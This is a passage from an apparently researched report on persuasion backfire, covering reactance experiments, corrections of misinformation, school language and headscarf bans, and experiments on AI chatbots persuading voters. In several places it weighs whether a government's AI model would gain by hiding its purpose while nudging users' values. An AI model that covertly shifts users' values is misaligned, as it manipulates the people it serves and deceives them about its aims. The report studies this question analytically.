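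Cox and his colleagues had no group that received no advice, so their experiment can't settle the matter either. One participant said the direct chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". But the researchers' coding had no category for people who became more determined to lapse, and they grouped a similar remark about spite with answers like "It did not change my position at all".

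*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) was much bigger and did include the missing group. It randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read a forceful, shaming message, a message that supported their freedom to choose, or nothing. People noticed the pressure in the forceful message, but their defiance averaged 2.79, the same as in the group that read nothing. Defiance averaged 2.54 after the supportive message. Intentions to keep a distance over the next week differed too little to matter in practice, averaging 5.54 after the forceful message, 5.56 after the supportive message and 5.60 with no message.

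This is good evidence against a general backfire effect. Most participants already intended to keep their distance, so their intentions had plenty of room to fall, but they didn't. It is weaker evidence about pressure in general. Everyone had been hearing orders about the pandemic for months, so even the group that read nothing had been under pressure, and one more paragraph may have added little.

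Reversal may still happen in particular groups. Schumpe and Leander describe a pilot study in which researchers pointed out to people the harm their own behavior was doing. Those with little commitment to the goal behind the behavior became less willing to continue, while the highly committed became more willing. The University of Erfurt's *New study on reactance in health communication* describes an experiment that suggests a plausible mechanism. The more a message about healthy eating annoyed people, the more meat-related words they found in a word puzzle. Annoyance seems to have drawn their attention to the food they were supposed to avoid, although finding more of these words doesn't show that they would eat more meat.

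### From health advice to values

Health advice is a fairly easy case for a persuader. Most people already want to avoid tooth decay, and a smoker may well agree with the message while resenting its tone. Someone who wants people to care more about tradition and less about novelty can't count on the same agreement about the goal. Reynolds-Tylus also notes that most participants in this research have been adolescents or college students.

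Brehm's theory predicts more reactance when the threatened freedom matters more, and choosing what to live for presumably matters more than a daily choice like flossing. Li and Shi found stronger reactance to messages about habits, according to Hong Kong Baptist University, which suggests that people guard the freedoms they use regularly. But people seldom think about their value priorities, so they could react unusually strongly when someone openly attacks their values and very little when nobody draws attention to them.

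The chatbot experiment provides tentative evidence for the first possibility. Participants found direct orders less persuasive in the scenarios about voting, travel and saving water than in those about their own diet, sleep and money. The polite chatbot was about equally persuasive in both. One participant complained, "It had no place in pushing me to vote or not." Whether people feel pushed also depends on their politics. In *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every pro-environmental message, whatever images it used. Rode et al. (2022) cite earlier work in which climate skeptics reported increased reactance to a message about the scientific consensus on climate change.

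Here too, stronger reactance does not necessarily push people's views in the opposite direction. The study most closely related to values, *I won't listen if I think we're losing our way*, tested messages against prejudice toward Muslims. It compared people high and low in right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to favor obedience, convention and punishment for people who defy convention. When a member of their own group criticized a ban, people low in authoritarianism became less prejudiced. People high in authoritarianism became neither more nor less prejudiced, whichever message they received.

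On this evidence, a government that openly lectured its citizens about tradition would probably bore or irritate many of those who disagreed and convert few of them. It would be less likely to drive them the other way. A polite, open campaign would avoid some of the irritation, so the government would have less to gain from secrecy. But these experiments measured reactions to a message or two, and mostly what people said they would do. They did not test what happens when a persuader keeps up the pressure for years, or when people hear it as an attack on who they are.

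## Do corrections strengthen the beliefs they attack?

Most reactance studies measure how far pressure weakens persuasion. The best-known evidence that persuasion can backfire comes from separate research by political scientists and psychologists on correcting false beliefs. If correcting a factual error makes people cling to it, then openly challenging their values looks reckless, and a persuader has a strong reason to hide the attempt.

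### The Iraq experiment

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the term "backfire effect" famous. In fall 2005, Nyhan and Reifler asked 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock Associated Press article about a speech in which President George W. Bush said there had been a real risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version with an extra paragraph about an official report, which concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons, and no program to make them, when the United States invaded in 2003.

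The students then rated their agreement with a statement that Saddam was still running a program to build weapons of mass destruction when the invasion began, could make such weapons and already held a large supply, but had managed to "hide or destroy" them before American troops got there. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among the other students, 13% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 22% of those who did not.

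Nyhan and Reifler thought the conservatives had argued against the correction in their heads. This would have left them with more reasons in mind to believe the weapons existed than if nobody had challenged them. Distrust of the press alone wouldn't explain the result, since a reader who distrusts a correction can just ignore it.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives, though. If about half of them read each version of the article, the difference was roughly five students.

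The result also failed to replicate in spring 2006, when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test as one of several experiments with 197 students. They used a shorter correction and a simpler statement that left out the part about hiding or destroying weapons. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. By then the war may have mattered less to them, or the simpler statement may have left less room for argument. The original wording could also have confused conservatives, because the first correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical weapons. Those who accepted it might have found "hide or destroy" easier to agree with.

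Their other experiments were similarly mixed. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue seemed to backfire. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who didn't see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research persuaded conservatives and moderates but had little effect on liberals. A fifth experiment, on a claim by the filmmaker Michael Moore about the war in Afghanistan, found nothing notable.

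### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the effect on a much larger scale and expected to find it. They picked polarized issues and ran experiments during the 2016 presidential primaries. They often corrected what a politician had implied rather than literally said. For example, Hillary Clinton had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence" although gun violence had fallen by about half in 20 years. Across five experiments, 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, they found no correction that triggered backfire.

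An earlier draft, covering 36 issues, had one exception, again weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that his team could reproduce the backfire effect with a "convoluted survey item" but not with a simpler one. He also said people were especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicted the other party. Partisanship therefore affected how much people changed their beliefs, but it rarely made them move away from the correction.

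Corrections are a narrow kind of persuasion. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) tested arguments and evidence about policy, and measured what people wanted as well as what they believed. They use "backlash" to mean what this report calls backfire. They first surveyed people to find out which side they were on, and later showed them randomly assigned material, some favoring the policy and some opposing it.

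The first experiment, with a representative sample of 2,122 Americans, took place shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw graphs from an invented academic study of gun control. Most effects were tiny, perhaps because the subject was getting so much news coverage. The clearest effect contradicted the backfire prediction. Evidence that gun laws don't work reduced support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had favored them.

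In the second experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against it wanted a minimum wage about $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one video on each side. Opponents who saw two videos in favor wanted one about 60 cents higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

The third experiment was based on a 1979 study in which the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. Both sides reported becoming more extreme. Guess and Coppock updated the materials and varied the evidence. People who read two studies suggesting that the death penalty reduces crime believed more in deterrence than people who read two suggesting that it increases crime, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was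 almost the same for supporters and opponents.

Of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. They acknowledge that this can't rule out backfire in individuals, because the average can move toward the evidence even if a few people move away from it. If that happened often, opinions should have become more spread out. They generally didn't in the gun and death penalty experiments, but there was some sign of it in the minimum wage experiment, which could mean that a few people moved away from the evidence or only that some moved further toward it than others.

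### Defending a worldview or misremembering a claim

Researchers have proposed two reasons why a correction might backfire, and *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviews the evidence for both. In worldview backfire, the kind Nyhan and Reifler had in mind, a correction challenges something people are committed to, and they defend it. In familiarity backfire, a correction repeats the false claim and so makes it more familiar. Someone who reads that apricot seeds do not cure cancer may, weeks later, remember a connection between the two but forget that it was false.

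Only worldview backfire resembles reactance. Someone who misremembers a health leaflet isn't protecting her freedom from anybody, and a politer leaflet wouldn't help her.

The evidence for worldview backfire comes almost entirely from subgroups, and the subgroup differs from study to study. In one vaccine study, the backfire appeared among people with the least favorable attitudes to vaccines, and in another among those most worried about side effects. In studies of climate messages, it appeared among Republicans, or only among Republicans with a strong interest in politics. In a study of the myth that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels", it appeared among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find one whose beliefs moved away from the correction by chance. When Haglin repeated one of the vaccine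 studies with identical methods and questions, she found no backfire.

Familiarity backfire has even less support. The idea started with an unpublished study of a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. The best published evidence came from a 2017 experiment on 120 people by Pluviano and colleagues. A week after reading myths about childhood vaccines alongside the facts, participants believed more strongly that vaccines have side effects and are linked to autism than people who had read unrelated health advice.

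Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated that experiment with 380 people in Britain. They measured each outcome with seven questions instead of the original's one. They also added a group that read the myths labelled as myths but without the facts, which should have been the condition most likely to produce familiarity backfire. The myths and facts together reduced false beliefs. No version of the material increased them, immediately or a week later.

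Claims that are new to people might be an exception, because a correction introduces them to the falsehood. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes an experiment that found a small effect of this kind and a preregistered attempt to repeat it. Across the whole series of experiments, corrections generally left people no more convinced of a claim than people who had never seen it.

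Repeating a claim without correcting it does increase belief in it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues call this illusory truth effect extremely robust. A persuader can use it to influence people while giving them very little to react against.

### How a noisy question can produce backfire

A survey question is unreliable if the same people answer it differently on different days without having changed their minds. Unreliable questions can make a correction appear to backfire even when it has worked on everybody.

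Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they believe that Marmite, a British spread made from yeast, contains meat. Few people have thought about this, so everyone's underlying belief is 5, but on any given day a third of them answer 3, a third answer 5 and a third answer 7, at random. Half of them then read a correction that lowers everyone's underlying belief by one point. Three weeks later, everyone answers again. Those who did not read the correction answer 3, 5 or 7 at random, as before, while those who read it now answer 2, 4 or 6.

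| First answer | Average second answer, no correction | Average second answer, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 |

Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high score to be followed by a more ordinary one, can make a correction seem to strengthen a belief that it actually weakened. People who first answered 3 average 4 after reading the correction, but similar people who read nothing average 5. The correction therefore left this group's belief a point lower than it would otherwise have been, as it did for everyone else. The same artifact can mislead researchers who study moral judgment.

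Individual changes in rating are misleading in the same way. In this example, the correction worked on everyone who read it, yet one in nine of them raised their rating by two points or more (from 3 to 6), compared with one in three people who read nothing.

Nyhan and Reifler asked their question only once, after the article, so regression to the mean can't explain their result. But noise can still make a correction appear to backfire. If two groups of 16 people answered the Marmite question at random, and one had read a correction that had no effect, that group's average would still be at least a point higher about one time in 20. Someone who tests several issues and several political groups has a fair chance of finding such a difference by accident.

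The published results are consistent with noise explaining some of the backfire effects. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found backfire in 37% of results based on a single question but only 8% of those based on several questions, which tend to average out random errors.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, then tested the explanation directly. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims, some trivial, like the one about Marmite, and others politically charged, like the claim that the gender pay gap exists because women earn less for the same job. After each rating, one group learned that the claim was false and why, while the other received no correction. Both groups rated the claims again three weeks later.

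The researchers defined a claim's backfire rate as the share of corrected people who raised their rating by at least two points. In the first experiment it averaged 13%, while 24% of people who received no correction raised their ratings by as much. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and no claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate with a correction than without one.

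Reliability was measured by how closely the first and second ratings matched among people who saw no correction. Claims with less reliable ratings had higher backfire rates. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −.61 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second, so differences in reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation in backfire rates. Whether people thought a claim important, for themselves or for society, made no detectable difference. Corrections of strongly believed claims were no more likely to backfire, and in the second experiment they were less likely to.

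Some of that correlation is close to inevitable, since ratings that fluctuate will sometimes rise. The study therefore shows that noise alone can produce apparent backfire, but it doesn't rule out real backfire. Reliability may also be low either because the question is poor or because people haven't made up their minds.

### The evidence that remains

The most serious remaining evidence comes from a field experiment that the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side of politics. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative than comparable Republicans who didn't. Democrats who followed the conservative bot moved slightly to the left, but the shift was small enough to be chance.

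This experiment improves on the laboratory studies by exposing people to opposing views for weeks instead of minutes, and by doing so where they actually read about politics. It also differs from those studies because participants saw a daily stream of their political opponents' usual talk, rather than factual corrections or evidence. Seeing that talk may have reminded them whose side they were on.

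*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail's result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which exposure to news from outlets on the other side reduced affective polarization, the extent to which people like their own party more than the other one. The results may differ because people react against opposing partisans more than against opposing news. But they could both be right even if that explanation is wrong, because the experiments used different platforms and measured different things. Bail's team asked about political positions, while the Facebook experiment measured feelings toward the parties.

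Some studies have found smaller signs of backfire. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* concerns corrections of claims that readers have not seen, which can make them wonder why anyone would deny such claims. Skeptical readers showed some backfire in their open-ended answers but none on rating scales. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found some evidence that a message lowered left-wing participants' intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways, and suggests measurement error as one possible reason.

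Warnings given in advance can also have unintended effects. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* found that short videos about manipulation techniques generally helped, but made some people more willing to share certain manipulative posts and worse at judging honest ones. These effects were typically small and depended on the context.

Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, largely agrees with his critics. He writes that journalists and other researchers overgeneralized from two results out of five, and that later work strongly suggests backfire is "extremely rare in practice". Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) likewise advises fact-checkers not to avoid making corrections for fear of backfire.

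False beliefs can nevertheless last for years. In 2015, 42% of Americans still thought that troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan's explanation is that corrections usually work, but their effects fade and they don't reach the people who need them. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that number had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. Meanwhile, politicians and friendly media keep repeating claims their supporters like.

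### From facts to values

A person can give up a false belief about Iraq and keep everything they care about. Someone whose values are attacked has more to lose by giving in, and can't be refuted in the same way, because no official report could show that tradition matters less than novelty.

In the same experiments, evidence seems to influence people's values less than their factual beliefs. Porter and Wood found that corrections improved people's grasp of the facts without changing their policy preferences. In the death penalty experiment, people who read two studies on one side differed from those who read two on the other by about one point in their beliefs about deterrence. Their attitudes to the death penalty itself differed by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. Nyhan describes how people accept an unwelcome fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for example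 by changing whom they blame for it. If this pattern holds, a factual argument aimed at someone's values would usually fail to change those values, and would seldom push them the other way.

Backfire may be more common when the target is a person's values, since corrections may provoke so little of it because they leave values alone. The 2022 finding that important claims backfired no more than trivial ones is reassuring about the pay gap, but it doesn't show how a devout person would respond to months of argument against devotion. Bail's experiment came closer to that kind of sustained challenge from the other side, and it also produced the most credible case of backfire. Nyhan thinks false beliefs are hardest to change once they are tied to a group identity, as many values already are.

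The lessons about measurement carry over more safely. People seldom think about how they rank their values, so their answers may vary from day to day even when the questionnaire is good. If an AI assistant encouraged users to care more about tradition and some reported caring less afterward, a study would need a comparison group and several questions about each value to show that the encouragement had backfired. It would need the same checks to show that the encouragement had worked.

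Nyhan argues that corrections fail because fact-checks reach few of the people who need them, and usually only once. An AI assistant that someone uses every day could avoid both problems, so its influence on that person's values may not fade by itself. Chatbots have already talked some people partly out of conspiracy theories.

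## Does imposing a culture on people harden their identity?

A government that bans a minority's language from its schools is trying to change much more than someone who corrects a single factual belief, and it can keep the ban in place for years. Researchers could not impose such a policy as an experiment. But some laws have applied only on one side of a state border, or only to people young enough to be in school, so economists and political scientists can compare the people who were affected with those who were not.

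### Banning German in Ohio and Indiana

In 1900, German immigrants and their children made up more than 10% of the American population. They ran a large network of church schools that taught in German, and other Americans generally saw them as law-abiding and quick to assimilate. That changed when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted the teaching of foreign languages in elementary schools. In 1919, Ohio and Indiana went further than almost all the others by banning German by name, even in private schools.

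In *Backlash* (2016), Vasiliki Fouka, a political scientist at Stanford, studied what became of the boys. She looked at men who had two German-born parents and lived near the borders between Ohio and Indiana, which had language laws, and Michigan and Kentucky, which did not. She traced 14,593 of them from the 1920 census to a later one, and used army records to see which sons of German immigrants volunteered in the Second World War.

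She compared two gaps, a method called difference-in-differences. Among men too old to have been in school under the ban, volunteering was about 2 percentage points lower in Ohio and Indiana than in Michigan and Kentucky. Among men young enough to have been in school, it was 9.6 points lower. A longstanding difference between the states could explain the gap among the older men, but not why the gap was larger among the younger men, so Fouka attributes the extra 7 points or so to the ban. This is a large effect, since only 13% of the younger men volunteered on average.

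The same men also gave their children more distinctively German names. Fouka scored each name from 0, for names such as Clyde that no German immigrant had, to 100, for names that only Germans had. The ban raised the scores by about as much as choosing Adelbert instead of Ted would.

Her result on marriage is much weaker. In the simplest comparison, the ban appeared to make men more likely to marry outside the German community. The estimate reversed only after Fouka accounted for the number of potential German spouses, with the ban then making men 7 to 9 points more likely to marry within the community. A summary of her research, SIOE's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, puts the effect at about one point. Fouka also checked how often she would get results as large as hers if she assigned the ban to states and age groups at random. The results for names and volunteering passed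 this test, but the one for marriage did not.

The main rival explanation is that people in Ohio and Indiana were more hostile to Germans, and that this hostility, rather than the ban, caused the backlash. Fouka replies that hostility peaked during the war, when it would have affected the older men at least as much. She also cites historians who found that Michigan had an equally intense campaign against German, which failed for largely accidental reasons. Men of Italian descent, who had no comparable schools to lose, showed no clear change in volunteering.

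Migration could also distort the comparison. Ferrara and Fishback (2020), in *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes*, found that Germans left counties with high war casualties, where anti-German feeling had grown. Fouka's census sample misses men who had left the border counties by 1920. But the families who cared most about German schooling had the strongest reason to leave the states that banned it. If they left, the remaining boys would have looked less German, so this kind of migration would hide a backfire effect rather than create one.

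### The son's freedom or the father's culture

These results don't show that the boys felt reactance, which in Brehm's theory is a drive to defend one's own freedom. A ten-year-old in Cincinnati may have been delighted to drop German grammar, while his father, alarmed that the school had stopped teaching German, started reading the Bible with him in German every evening. If the boy later named his own son Fritz, that would reflect his father's efforts, not a desire to regain a freedom he had lost in fourth grade.

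This would be identity defense, in which people hold more firmly to their nation, religion or other group because it seems to be under attack. Unlike reactance, it can be collective. Parents, priests and teachers can defend the group's identity on behalf of children who don't feel threatened, and the effects can outlast the law that provoked it. The Supreme Court struck down bans of this kind in private schools in 1923, but Fouka found that the bans still affected volunteering almost twenty years later.

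She explains them with a model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier of how parents pass on a culture. Children pick up a culture from school, from home and from other children. When the school stops teaching it, parents who care about it do more at home. This extra effort alone might make up only part of the loss, which would be resistance rather than backfire. But if other families do the same, each child also meets more children being raised as Germans, and together these influences can leave the child more German than if the school had kept teaching the culture.

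Some of the evidence fits this account well. The ban had a larger effect on names in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to schooling in German. Among men with a German father and a non-German mother, the ban seemed if anything to make children's names less German, though that estimate is imprecise. Worse schooling can't explain the results, because the boys affected by the ban stayed in school slightly longer. *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) also presents figures on Sunday schools and German-language church services as direct evidence that communities made up for what the schools had dropped.

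Other findings fit less well. The effect on names was larger where Germans were a smaller share of the population, although children there had fewer German friends to reinforce what they learned at home. Fouka argues that parents try harder when they can't rely on neighbors to help pass on their culture. Volunteering also fell about as much among men with one German parent as among those with two. Perhaps some of them resented a government that had treated their families as enemies, which would be backlash but wouldn't require a stronger attachment to German culture.

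Experiments are better suited to detecting reactance in individuals. In 2023, the political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman published experiments on coercive threats between states and argued that reactance helps explain why people want to resist such threats. Experiments like these can separate the effect of a threat from the history of a particular conflict, but they can't show a collective response, such as a community organizing Sunday schools. Even in an experiment, it may be hard to tell whether someone who reads about a foreign threat to their country is defending their own freedom to choose or the nation they belong to.

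### Headscarves in French schools

In 2004, France banned conspicuous religious symbols from public primary and secondary schools. The law also covered large crosses, turbans and skullcaps, but its main target was the Muslim headscarf. *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (Abdelgadir and Fouka, 2019) compared Muslim women young enough to have been in school that year with slightly older Muslim women, then compared that difference with the difference between non-Muslim women in the same age groups.

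The younger women identified more with France, by 0.23 standard deviations, and were very slightly more religious, by 0.07. If the ban had hardened Muslim identity at the expense of French identity, they should have identified less with France. Among the most devout women, however, religiosity rose more than average, and identification with France may have fallen.

Reactions varied among the people interviewed. One woman said that some girls put on the headscarf "as an act of resistance because they felt attacked". Another said she was born in France, spoke the language and obeyed the law, and was therefore as French as anyone.

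Only 639 of France's 10 million pupils arrived wearing a conspicuous religious symbol when the law took effect, so most of the women in the study had probably lost no freedom that they were using. They may have reacted instead to how schools treated Muslims, although the girl who put on a headscarf because she felt attacked sounds like a clear case of reactance. The younger women reported more racism at school than the comparison predicted, but no more in shops, hospitals or public transport. The ban also seems to have disrupted their education, raising the share who failed to finish secondary school by 3.9 percentage points.

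Montpetit (2026), in *Behind the Veil of Origin*, casts doubt on that last estimate. When Abdelgadir and Fouka studied education, they used a father's birthplace to decide who counted as Muslim. Montpetit instead used women's own statements about their religion and found no clear effect of the 2004 law. One likely reason is that most schools had already banned the headscarf within a few years of 1994, when the education minister, François Bayrou, told them to.

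Researchers disagree about the effects of the 1994 instruction too. Maurin and Navarrete (2023), in *Behind the veil*, found that girls of Muslim origin did better at school after it and that mixed marriages became more common. They argue that girls had previously faced trouble at school if they wore a headscarf or at home if they didn't, and the ban gave them an excuse that their parents would accept. Montpetit found the opposite, an 11-point fall in the share of Muslim women who completed high school, from 61% beforehand. But this estimate is uncertain, because under a stricter test designed for comparisons between a small number of religious groups, it was statistically significant in the basic analysis but not after Montpetit allowed for the women's family circumstances at 15.

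The criticism about birthplace doesn't apply to Abdelgadir and Fouka's findings on identity, because those came from a survey in which women reported their religion. But the criticism about timing does apply, because many of the older women in their comparison had attended schools that already banned headscarves.

Montpetit found a similar combination after 1994. Affected Muslim women identified more with France, but were also more likely to wear headscarves or other religious clothing in public and to have friends mainly of their own religion. Montpetit reports in the abstract that they were more religious, but writes in the introduction that there is "no clear evidence of a religious backlash".

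Another problem with both studies is that they asked women about their religion years after the bans. If some less devout women had stopped calling themselves Muslim by then, the rest would be more religious on average even if nobody had become more devout. It is also unclear whether parents played the role they may have played in Ohio. Montpetit found little sign that Muslim parents responded strategically. For instance, affected girls were no more likely to attend private schools, where the ban did not apply. The French evidence is therefore more informative about how the women saw themselves than about an organized defense of their culture, and it can't separate reactance from the effect of feeling unwelcome.

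### Serbian radio in Croatia

People can also become more hostile to another group when nobody is imposing anything on them. Serbia and Croatia fought a war in the 1990s, and many Croats near the border can pick up Serbian public radio. Its programs are meant for Serbs in Serbia, and most Croats who listen do so for the nonpolitical content. In *Cross-border media and nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) found that Croatian villages with reception gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties and had more ethnically offensive graffiti than villages without it.

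Villages within range of a Serbian transmitter may differ from other villages in ways that could also explain their hostility, such as being closer to Serbia or having suffered more in the war. The researchers therefore added a laboratory experiment, which found that exposure to Serbian radio increased anti-Serbian feeling among Croats. This makes it more likely that the broadcasts caused at least some of the hostility in the villages, though the experiment doesn't establish how many votes the radio changed.

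Brehm's theory doesn't explain this case very well. A Croat who dislikes what she hears can change the station, and the presenter isn't trying to make up her mind for her. She may just have learned something unpleasant about what people across the border think of Croats. The villagers' votes are better evidence of identity defense than of reactance, because they suggest that a perceived threat to the nation strengthened nationalism. In this respect the radio resembles the Twitter bot that left Republicans more conservative in Bail's experiment.

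### When state teaching works

Governments also succeed at changing people's beliefs. China rewrote its high school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, explicitly to shape young people's ideology, and introduced the new curriculum in different provinces in different years. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing to compare students who had studied the new books with students who had studied the old ones. They read government documents to find out what officials wanted students to believe, then checked whether students believed it.

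In a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University, those who had studied a new school curriculum had more positive views of how China is governed. The evidence on behavior was mixed, so the change may not have gone deep. Some students may also have been repeating the right answer, because the reform changed the college entrance exams too, and students at one of the country's most selective universities must have been unusually good at learning what examiners wanted. Even so, there is no sign that the teaching turned them against the views it promoted.

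A case from Spain involves identity more directly. Fouka describes research by Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella on Catalonia, where schools reintroduced teaching in Catalan after the Franco dictatorship. The change led people to identify more strongly with the cause of Catalan independence and to vote more often for Catalanist parties. Unlike the schools in Ohio, which took away a minority's language, these schools were teaching most children the language of their own region.

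Many such policies do very little. In a study summarized by SIOE, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer looked at American laws that required schools to teach in English. Most of these laws did not single out German. On average, immigrant children who grew up under them were no more or less likely to speak English fluently, stay in school or serve in the army in the Second World War, and most were learning English quickly anyway.

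### What separates the cases

| Case | Compulsory? | Foreign source? | Singles out a minority? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on German | Yes | No | Yes | Stronger German identity |
| English-only laws | Yes | No | Immigrants in general | Little change |
| French headscarf bans | Yes | No | Yes, in practice | Both identities somewhat stronger |
| Serbian radio | No | Yes | No | More hostility toward Serbs |
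| China's curriculum | Yes | No | No | Attitudes moved as intended |
| Teaching in Catalan | Yes | No | No | Stronger Catalan identity, as intended |

Compulsion alone can't explain why identities harden. Many Chinese students came to agree with textbooks they had no choice about, while Croats who could switch off the radio became more nationalist. The pressure can also come from within a country, as it did when Ohio and Indiana passed their own laws against German.

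Singling out a minority looks like a more promising explanation. The ban on German targeted one group and the English-only laws mostly didn't, which may be why only the ban had a clear effect on identity. But Turkey is a counterexample, because the reform that made schools more secular there affected the Muslim majority. According to research by Seyhun Orcan Sakalli that Montpetit describes, people completed less schooling after the reform and became more religious, especially in districts that were already pious.

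Organized opposition probably matters too, but it isn't enough by itself. German Lutherans and Catholics were well organized, and had helped repeal an earlier language law in Wisconsin within two years. But their churches fought the proposed ban in Michigan as fiercely as the one in Ohio, and the sons of German immigrants in Michigan are part of Fouka's comparison group. If a heated campaign were enough to harden an identity, it should have done so in both states. Organization may have made more difference after the ban passed, when churches could teach some of what the schools had dropped.

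Most of the cases fit a pattern in which people reacted more strongly the more attached they already were to the thing under attack. Fouka found the strongest reaction in Lutheran counties, Sakalli in pious districts, and Abdelgadir and Fouka among devout women. The Chinese reform, by contrast, promoted a favorable view of the students' own government, which most of them could adopt without giving up a language or a religion. But the pattern rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, and researchers may have chosen some of them because something dramatic had happened.

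Fouka concludes from the wider literature that schools are better at building a national identity when the goal is attainable, the rewards are high and enforcement is strict. The point about enforcement agrees with the finding that people react against restrictions they might escape and rationalize those they can't. Limited enforcement may also help explain why the German ban failed, since the state could control what happened in classrooms but not at home or in church.

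Rewards seem to work better than orders. In a separate study of efforts to Americanize immigrants in the early twentieth century, Fouka found that programs that made integration more beneficial led more immigrants to become citizens, speak English well and marry people born in the United States. Programs that told immigrants how to behave had no effect or made integration less likely. Both kinds of program openly aimed to make immigrants more American, so openness about that aim can't by itself explain why the second kind failed.

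## Does AI persuasion need to be hidden or personalized?

Unlike the bans on German and on headscarves, a chatbot has no legal force, and anyone who dislikes its replies can close the window. That might make people less defensive. Or they might resent a machine trying to change their values and refuse to change their minds. If so, the regional government in the earlier example would have good reason to conceal its assistant's purpose. Most of the evidence comes from large experiments in which AI models argued with people about politics, often openly.

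### Persuasion in the open

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them.

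The AI still persuaded people. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Carney AI than after one with the AI that favored his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The gap for Poilievre was 9.8 points. In Poland the gaps were 9.5 and 6.3 points, and in the United States 3.1 points for Kamala Harris and 2.2 for Donald Trump. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so a single conversation did less than these figures suggest. Even so, Lin and colleagues say the effects on candidate preference were larger than those typical of video advertisements.

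Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the United Kingdom, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The consent form had warned them that they might talk to an AI. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

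On average, people who had these conversations ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the effect.

Disclosing an AI's purpose doesn't stop it from persuading people, but may still make it less persuasive. The researchers gave everyone the same information about the AI, so they couldn't measure how much more people would have changed their views if they had known less. Measuring that would require an experiment that discloses the AI's purpose to some people and not to others.

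A referee on an earlier draft of Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* also pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments.

### Facts against technique

A persuader worried about resistance might prefer an indirect approach. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several by randomly giving the model one of eight sets of instructions. These approaches included storytelling, deep canvassing (drawing out the person's views at length before arguing), and moral reframing (connecting the position to the person's own moral values).

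Presenting lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than that instruction, although a human might use them better than these models did.

The number of checkable claims seems to have mattered a good deal. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to use information, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions in the experiments.

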